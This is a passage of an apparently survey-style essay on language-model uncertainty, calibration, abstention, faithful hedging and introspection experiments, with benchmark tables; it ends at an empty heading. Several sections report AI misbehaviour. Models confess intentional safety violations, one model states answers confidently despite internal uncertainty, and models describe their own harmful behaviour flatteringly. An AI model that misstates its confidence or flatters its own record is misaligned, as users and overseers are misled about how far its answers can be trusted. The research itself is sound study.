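The formula shows that a limit exists but doesn't give its value. A real model's state consists of thousands of numbers and almost never repeats exactly, so nobody can find p_h by counting. Researchers can only train a predictor on the state and test it on new questions, and a poor result may be due to a weakness in the predictor. The limit applies only to reports made from the model's own state. A stronger model that checks the answer has other information, which may be why Kapoor and colleagues' Mistral-based estimator predicted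 LLaMA-2's errors so well.

### What it costs to abstain

To show the effect of weak discrimination, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. The right answers tended to have higher confidence than the wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped (AUROC 0.71). The researchers then adjusted the confidence scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that overlap was the only remaining problem. The simulated model abstained whenever its confidence was below a threshold, and the researchers raised that threshold until the model answered only 5% of all questions wrongly.

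| AUROC | Right answers withheld to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

The first row is simple arithmetic. A model that abstains at random has to withhold 80% of everything to remove 80% of its errors.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones for every 100 questions, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would require withholding roughly 97% of the right answers, if the simulated distributions are accurate at their extremes.

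AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors, because that also depends on how the confidences are distributed. Model B, with an AUROC of 0.81, can cut its errors from 40% to 5% of all questions while withholding only a quarter of its right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors. A method that only makes a model more cautious moves it along the same curve, while better discrimination gives more right answers at the same error rate.

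### Evidence that the separation is poor

In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. A method that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

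They also point out that probes trained to detect true statements often fail on new kinds of statements, and that models make some errors with high intrinsic confidence. Their other evidence is a chart of leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most of the models answered nearly every question and made many errors, and the ones with few errors withheld many right answers. The chart compares models at one point in time, so it can't show whether past gains came from models knowing more or from models becoming more aware of what they know.

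In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained models to admit misconduct. Yona and colleagues report that the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability did not carry over to factual errors. They conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally.

That explanation is plausible, because a model that deliberately breaks a rule has some record of the rule and of what it did, while a model that gets a date wrong may have nothing marking the date as wrong. But a failure to generalize is weak evidence that the model lacks such a signal. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) also generalized poorly from trivia to story completion, but it did much better once the training included story completion. Training directly on factual errors would better test what the model can detect.

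### Higher figures on easier questions

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report much better discrimination. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and had each model state its confidence as a number along with its answer. Without extra training, DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.956 and Sonnet's was 0.937. At that level, a model that abstained when its confidence was low would lose very few right answers.

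These figures depend on only 9 wrong answers from DeepSeek and 8 from Sonnet, after the researchers excluded one disputed question. If DeepSeek had made one more error and stated it with more confidence than any right answer, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to 0.86. TriviaQA is also fairly easy for these models, which got more than 90% right, while Yona and colleagues' claim is mainly about rare facts.

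The study suggests that some published AUROC figures are too low. The researchers checked every supposed error by hand and found that automatic grading had marked seven right answers as wrong, including "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". When a grader marks a confident right answer as wrong, the model looks overconfident.

In a smaller test on longer text, DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave a confidence score for each. The researchers could settle 88 of the claims using Wikipedia, and only 5 of those were false. Average confidence was 0.92 for the true claims and 0.83 for the false ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. When the researchers kept an answer fixed and reworded the request for a confidence score, the scores for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

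### Right, wrong and withheld answers in recent models

Benchmark results for newer models allow a rougher test on harder facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model's accuracy minus its net score is its percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right |
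|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others.

When the benchmark was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. The next large gain is hard to reconcile with Yona and colleagues' claim. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro a net score of 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33. The newer model made 45% fewer errors, and its accuracy was only a point lower. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding 45% of the wrong answers also withholds about 17% of the right ones, which would have cut accuracy from 56% to about 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may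 know some facts that its predecessor didn't, which could hide part of this loss. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from better recognizing which questions it would get wrong and declining them.

In figures from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave many more wrong answers. Models with similar knowledge can therefore differ widely in how often they answer wrongly.

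Later gains fit the claim better. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67%, 12 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its share of wrong answers was also slightly higher than Gemini's because it withheld fewer answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the previous model, Fable 5, had the same imbalance, ranking first for accuracy but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors, but when it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than withholding one.

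Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate of wrong answers on such questions, both at 4%. A low rate doesn't prove good discrimination, since a model can also get one by declining almost everything. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is no higher than 64, so it got at most about two thirds of the questions right, well below Fable 5.2's 79%.

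Anthropic's tests include examples of both problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. This is the trade-off that Yona and colleagues describe. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In those cases the model had a usable signal of its uncertainty but its wording didn't reflect it, so a limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can't explain the problem.

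### Hedging by consistency

Yona and colleagues instead propose the goal of faithful uncertainty, under which "I am confident" means only that the model would probably answer the same way if asked again, and "I am unsure" means that it might well contradict itself. They consider this goal achievable in principle because it requires only information already inside the model, not the ability to tell which answers are true.

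Yona and colleagues argue that hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them removes the conflict between being helpful and avoiding hallucinations, which they define as confident errors. But if a model hedges 100 answers at a well-calibrated 60%, the reader still can't tell which 60 or so are right, and has to check the answers or accept the risk.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual measure of faithfulness, which is 1 minus the gap between the model's intrinsic confidence in an answer and the answer's decisiveness. To measure intrinsic confidence, the model answers the same question 20 more times, and the share of those answers that don't contradict the original is its confidence. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on its wording, as rated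 by another language model. If 8 of the 20 samples contradict an answer, its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. Its faithfulness is then 0.6 if it is stated flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, and 0.95 if it has a hedge that readers take as 65%.

A simple average of these scores would overrate models that are usually consistent, since a model that never hedges gets a faithfulness equal to its average confidence. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten confidence bins, average the faithfulness within each bin, then average the bins. The resulting score, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), is about 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain. The GPT and Gemini models they tested scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they didn't hedge at all. Asking for hedges raised most scores slightly, and the best result was 0.70. Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper gives 0.5 to 0.7 as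 the typical range for leading models.

A model that attached a 50% hedge to every answer would score 0.75 on cMFG, because intrinsic confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1 is on average 0.25 away from 0.5. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the score for hedging unrelated to the model's confidence, but that baseline is too low. cMFG rewards the uniform hedging that Yona and colleagues call uninformative, so a score in the 0.7s does not by itself show that the hedges vary with the model's confidence.

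A model could also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings, such as reliably using "perhaps" when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They averaged each model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences in which it used a given hedge. These averages predicted the confidence of new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order on different datasets, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader who learned what one model means by its hedges would therefore still misread them on a new subject.

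### Training for faithful hedges

Because faithfulness depends on the model's own answers, developers can train for it without an answer key. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. They estimated the model's confidence in each answer by comparing it with the other samples, then converted that confidence to a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70. Another language model worked the hedge into the sentence, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the results.

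The cMFG of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA and reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Only asking the model to express uncertainty gave 0.58 on PopQA. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the model's mix of answers hardly changed.

A score of 0.78 is barely above the 0.75 for a constant hedge, but the model did vary its hedges. It used "very likely" for the claim that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" for the claim that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. The second hedge shows a weakness of the conversion table. More than half of the trained model's PopQA answers came with "impossible" or "almost impossible". If ten samples give ten different directors, each answer is a guess, but a reader will take "it is impossible that he directed it" as a firm denial.

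*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its method, RLMF, has the model write a confidence number after each sentence and rewards numbers that match the agreement among the model's samples. Smaller rewards for correctness, calibration and format guard against side effects.

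RLMF also asks the model to predict how many of its confidence numbers are faithful. The accuracy of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

When a response is more faithful than the average for its question, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z. That part therefore counts up to twice as much if the model also judged the response accurately. In a second stage, another language model turns the numbers into hedges that suit the reader and the kind of text.

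The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They used cMFG*, a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

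GPT-5 scored 0.61 on cMFG* and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. A constant hedge can score above 0.75, because a model's confidence often covers less than the full range. But Liu and colleagues found that RLMF worked about equally well at every level of confidence, whereas a constant hedge would do badly at the extremes.

Self-prediction mattered most for Qwen. Without it, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on one of the other datasets, so its training hadn't carried over to that dataset. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. Llama was more faithful after RLMF than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but its intrinsic confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20.

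### Which confidence to be faithful to

The argument that faithful uncertainty is achievable depends on the model having a definite internal confidence to report. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that different ways of measuring this confidence give different results. They studied models that write out long reasoning before answering, and estimated the confidence of each step from the model's hidden states, from its token probabilities, and from agreement among ten continuations sampled from the same point. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, the three measures averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 on the same reasoning. Some of the difference comes from scaling, because the token-based measure has no natural maximum. Even so, whether a hedge counts as faithful may depend on which measure is used.

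Gani and colleagues found that training models to reason did not by itself make their hedges more faithful. Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Gani and colleagues scored the wording throughout the reasoning, not just the confidence in the final answer.

A more basic problem with using agreement among samples as a target is that a model can repeat the same error every time. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, three further samples all repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A perfectly faithful model would state all six of these errors as certain. Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, far below the AUROC of their stated confidence, so training these models to match their words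 to agreement could have made the words less useful. Three samples measure agreement very coarsely, which exaggerates the gap, but Tao and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini point the same way.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only adding knowledge can fix them.

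### Objections and replies

One objection Yona and colleagues consider is that users prefer decisive answers and that constant hedging looks incompetent. They reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest. This answers the complaint about constant hedging, but not the evidence that raters and reward models give hedged answers lower scores.

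Some worry that work on hedging will draw effort away from making models more accurate. Its proponents reply that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge to their models, and that the two kinds of work complement each other. A model that knows more still has gaps, and users may find its remaining errors harder to catch.

A model with search tools can look up what it doesn't know, and the search result changes the model's state, which can add the missing distinction. But Yona and colleagues argue that the model still has to recognize its uncertainty to decide when to search and to weigh a source that contradicts its own answer. They cite studies in which search agents without this awareness used their tools far more than they needed to.

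The most serious objection is that models represent the truth internally and researchers haven't yet learned to read it. Yona and colleagues welcome the search for better probes but doubt that any single representation of truth covers the whole range of rare facts. Fan and colleagues' weighted digits give the objection some support, because they separated an untrained model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's written numbers did. But that result came from maths problems, where a model can often find a mistake by checking its steps, and it has no comparable way to check a rarely mentioned birthplace.

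## The view that a learned hedge is not a report of the model's own state

A hedge can match a model's intrinsic confidence without depending on it. Models tend to be unsure about rare names, so a model that hedges on every rare name will often hedge where its sampled answers disagree, even if the name alone triggers the hedge. Sceptics argue that training needn't produce more than this kind of match, because examples and rewards teach the model where hedging words score well.

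A hedge that doesn't report the model's own state could still be calibrated. A weather almanac can give a 30% chance of rain for a date in May, based on a century of records, and be right on average without using any current weather observations. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic labels were similar, since they depended only on the type of problem.

Suppose a model gets 70% of medical questions right. On half of the questions, it gives the same answer in 90% of its samples and is right 90% of the time. On the other half, both figures are 50%. If it states 70% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but every statement is 20 points away from its intrinsic confidence, as measured by how often its samples agree.

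Models without calibration training seem to imitate how people express confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models' stated confidences were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, much like the numbers in human writing. This doesn't settle what a model's hedges depend on after calibration training.

### Conditions for a genuine self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective.

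A hedge must be accurate about the model, not about the world. Training for faithful uncertainty aims at this kind of accuracy.

A report of the model's own state must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example that fails this test. Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, then said its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done that, and was probably imitating human accounts of writing. A hedge based only on how often the model is right about that kind of question also fails, however well calibrated, because it would stay the same if the model became more or less sure of that particular answer.

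Lindsey's third condition, internality, is that the state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that writes two contradictory dates and then adds "I'm not certain" may be basing that hedge on the written dates, as any reader could. A hedge that comes before the answer, as in "I think it was 1921", meets this condition more easily, unless the model has already reasoned in writing.

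The last condition is a metacognitive representation, an internal record of being in the state. If researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to write "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without any internal record of its own state. "Perhaps" could likewise be just a word that tends to follow certain questions. Lindsey tests this condition only indirectly, and the wording of a hedge can't show whether the hedge meets the condition.

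Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter condition. They count a process as introspection only if it reveals the model's internal state more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, contrast this kind of inference with hunger, which people can recognize in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

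A hedge fails this stricter test if a second model could have supplied it just as reliably from the question and answer. Kapoor and colleagues successfully used one model to predict another's errors, which suggests that this is often possible.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same kind of examples about the first. Both models then predicted features of the first model's reply to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without writing out their reasoning. The first model predicted better. This is evidence of privileged access, because the second model should have done about as well if the examples contained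 everything a predictor needed.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage appears in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. Extra examples didn't help GPT-4o much at predicting Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

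The models also learned something about their own probabilities. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answer, but training on them reduced Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points on a task like this. Training to predict another model reduced the error only to 21.3.

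Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the ability disappeared for long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write. A model also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether it would give in to hints or to follow-up questions like "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. This is discouraging for hedging, because a model's readiness to abandon an answer seems more closely related to confidence than the second letter of an animal's name is.

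Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that such comparisons must allow for how similar the two models are. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured which one a model preferred in two ways:

- by the difference in the log probabilities it assigned to the sentences
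- by asking it directly, for example which was the better English sentence

If a model has privileged access, its answers to the direct questions should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, but they did not. Similar models predicted one another better than dissimilar ones did, though a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. An experiment on choosing the next word had the same result, even with nonsense sentences that had no correct answer.

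The test is well designed but may not be sensitive enough to detect a small advantage. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures of grammatical preference never exceeded 0.25. The models also had no training in predicting themselves. Before such training, Binder and colleagues' models did little better than always guessing the most common answer, so the findings are compatible if models have to be taught to predict themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection about similarity still applies, because Binder and colleagues compared models from different families.

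### Reporting a setting from the style of the text

Song and colleagues' other experiments concern sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Comșa and Shanahan had described a case in which Gemini correctly inferred from its own responses that its temperature was low. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. The researchers varied the actual temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

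The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. When the researchers compared only clearly low and clearly high temperatures, the models' self-reports were no more accurate than chance or another model's guesses from the same prompt and sentence.

A hedge that depends on a rare name would be the same kind of mistake, because it would reflect the style of the question rather than the model's state. But temperature is a weak test case for confidence. It is applied to the output probabilities after the network has computed them, so the model has no direct access to it. The network's own computation determines how strongly the model favours one answer, so the strength of that preference could in principle influence a hedge directly.

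### Descriptions of AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models' descriptions of their behaviour are about themselves or about AI assistants in general. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user's objections, then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. One evaluation measured accuracy in different exam subjects, which is the closest of the nine to what a hedge should track. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

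| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Accuracy by exam subject |
|---|---|---|
| Model describes itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Model describes AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Model describes itself after seeing the test questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Model describes AI agents in general after seeing the test questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Average of other models' descriptions of themselves after seeing the test questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
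| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Averaging other models' descriptions has an unfair advantage because it cancels out some of their errors. In a more direct comparison, predictions that models made after seeing the questions correlated at 0.27 with the models' own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

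The exam results also show how well a model could predict its own accuracy from general knowledge of what AI finds difficult. If a model's behaviour has a correlation of r with the other models' average, and measurement noise limits any predictor to a correlation of c, the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is 1 − (r/c)². For exam subjects, this was about 4%. A model that had learned only which subjects are hard for AI could therefore predict nearly all the reliable variation in its accuracy across subjects. Self-knowledge may add more when predicting accuracy on individual questions within a subject.

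The one effect of naming the model itself was to make the predictions more flattering. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 points lower than when the model described AI agents in general, and predicted exam scores were higher.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed it, most of all in Llama 3.3 70B. Blandfort and Pawar say this model's predictions partly described its old behaviour. In their figures, though, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with the old behaviour it had trained on, so it didn't just memorize its record. Its predictions may have tracked the change, or its behaviour may have moved towards its predictions.

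In a separate test, they gave models the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its general self-descriptions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a network computes its response to the current prompt and can learn to report on it, but that its general tendencies aren't represented anywhere in that computation. If so, their negative results count more against a statement like "I'm unreliable on medieval history" than against "probably 1921", which concerns one answer.

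### Planting a state and asking about it

Lindsey tested whether a model's reports are grounded in its internal state by changing that state directly. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the internal state of a Claude model as it processed "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's internal state while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

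At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, it responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

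Another experiment tested whether a model can use an earlier state to judge its own output. Researchers put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its state before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so a reader could not have told them apart.

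*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models can detect injections too, and traced when this ability appears in training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning didn't produce the ability, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses did. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, so some of the ability had been hidden. A model's denial that it has noticed anything can therefore be a learned habit as well.

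The models' detection may be fairly crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could detect an anomaly but not identify it, and that their guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) mentions related work in which models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to their input, which suggests a general response to anything unusual.

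Detecting that something is wrong might be enough for hedging, because "I'm not sure" doesn't have to identify the problem. But the experiments introduced a strong, artificial disturbance into the network, and not knowing someone's birthplace may not disturb it at all. The experiments show that a model's words can depend on its internal state, but they don't show that its hedges do.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

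Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied whether language models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, compute their confidence when asked for it or beforehand. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked for its confidence. In these models, each token can draw only on the text before it. If the internal state at the line break just after the answer already determines the stated confidence, the model must have computed that confidence before reaching the request.

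They tested this in several ways:

- They replaced the state at the line break with one from a question where the model had low confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect.
- They stopped the position where the model states its confidence from drawing on the line break. With a short prompt, this changed up to 21% of the stated numbers. Stopping it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.
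- They altered the state just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token. This had no effect on stated confidence.

The model therefore forms its confidence from the answer's tokens, stores it at the line break and retrieves it later. The stored state contains information beyond the output probabilities. It explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10%.

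This is strong evidence of grounding, because changing an internal state changed the report. But that state is the model's assessment of a written answer, not the process that produced the answer. The same text always produces the same internal state, so the model would have stated the same confidence if a person had written the answer. The link also passes through text the model has already written, which is hard to reconcile with Lindsey's internality condition. In the "bread" experiment, by contrast, the model's state before the word affected what it said about that word.

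Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process amounts to introspection in a stronger sense. They checked that the answers contained no hedging words, so their results concern confidence stated after an answer. A hedge that comes before the answer, as in "I think it was 1921", can't depend on an assessment the model stores after "1921".

Some models' stated confidence seems to reflect little of what they have computed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments in which probes of the internal state separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. The paper calls this a readout failure. Training that repaired the readout would tie stated confidence more closely to the internal state, but training that taught the model which topics are hard could improve calibration just as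 much.

### Whether the right causal dependence is enough

Some researchers consider privileged access too strict a requirement. Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. They point out that, on some accounts, people also infer their own mental states, using the same understanding of behaviour that they apply to others. Someone who says "I think it's Canberra" may be judging by how long the name took to come to mind, and a listener could use the pause before the answer as a cue.

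People can also fail a test for privileged access. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* describes a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people explained the causes of their own behaviour and outside observers did just as well by guessing. That result is about why people did something, not how sure they are of a fact, so it doesn't show that people lack privileged access to their own confidence. But it suggests that language models shouldn't have to meet a standard that people often miss.

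Whether the reply works depends on what counts as the right causal process. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that Comșa and Shanahan's definition is plausible only if that process is specified. A rare name can cause both a hedge and disagreement among the model's samples, so the two occur together even though neither causes the other. A hedge produced this way therefore fails even the weaker standard.

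For someone reading an answer, whether the hedge depends on what the model knows probably matters more than whether the model has privileged access to its own state. A hedge is still useful even if a second model could have supplied it, but one that depends only on the topic will go wrong whenever the model's knowledge of that topic changes or varies from one question to the next.

### Teaching a model one new fact

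Researchers can separate the two kinds of hedge by changing what the model knows while keeping the question the same. Suppose a model hedges when asked where Ilse Varga, a made-up botanist, was born, and names 11 different towns across 20 samples. Researchers fine-tune it on a few sentences that give her birthplace as Pécs, until it names the same town in 19 of 20 samples. They then repeat the question in a new conversation. The hedge should weaken if it reports the model's state, but not if it depends on the topic, because the question is still about the birthplace of an obscure botanist.

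Adding the fact to the prompt would be a worse test, because an outside observer could read it there too. But fine-tuning has its own problem. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes how an intervention can change both a state and the report of it without the report depending on the state. Here, the fine-tuning sentences also make Varga's name more familiar, and if they contain no hedges, they may teach the model to sound sure in general. Two further questions help to separate these explanations.

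| What the hedge depends on | Varga's birthplace (taught) | Varga's year of birth (not taught) | Another obscure botanist's birthplace (not taught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in this answer | Weakens | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Topic | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Familiarity of the name | Weakens | Weakens | Unchanged |
| Tone of the new sentences | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

The pattern in the first row would be the best evidence that the hedge reports the model's state, provided the model's samples still disagree on the two untaught questions. The researchers would need to repeat the test with many invented people, because a single hedge could change by chance. They could also teach the model a false birthplace for a real person. If the hedge reports the model's state, it should weaken then too, even though the answer is now wrong.

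Two experiments come close to this test. In Park and colleagues' work with invented facts, training improved the model's self-reports on those facts too. Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Both results suggest that self-reports can track changes in the model, but neither experiment involved an unprompted hedge, and causal bypassing could explain some of the effect.

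If a hedge didn't weaken, that wouldn't prove that the model could never report its state. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that self-reports can lag behind what a model has learned. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had hidden preferences about five features, and the training data included choices but no descriptions of the preferences. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The new-fact test should therefore continue well past the point where the model first gets the answer right.

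Atkinson and colleagues also offer a way to check for bypassing. They scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to describing them. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. Researchers could use the same method to compare the weights that produce "Pécs" with the weights that weaken the hedge. If they are largely the same, the hedge probably depends on the new knowledge. If they are mostly different, the model may have learned the fact and the more confident tone separately.

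## Whether a model can tell what its training data lacked

At the start of that test, Ilse Varga's birthplace is a coverage gap, because no document in the model's training data gives it. The researchers know this because they made her up, but the model doesn't have that information. One argument against trained hedging is that a model can't determine when to hedge, because it can't check what its training data contained.

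### What an audit would need

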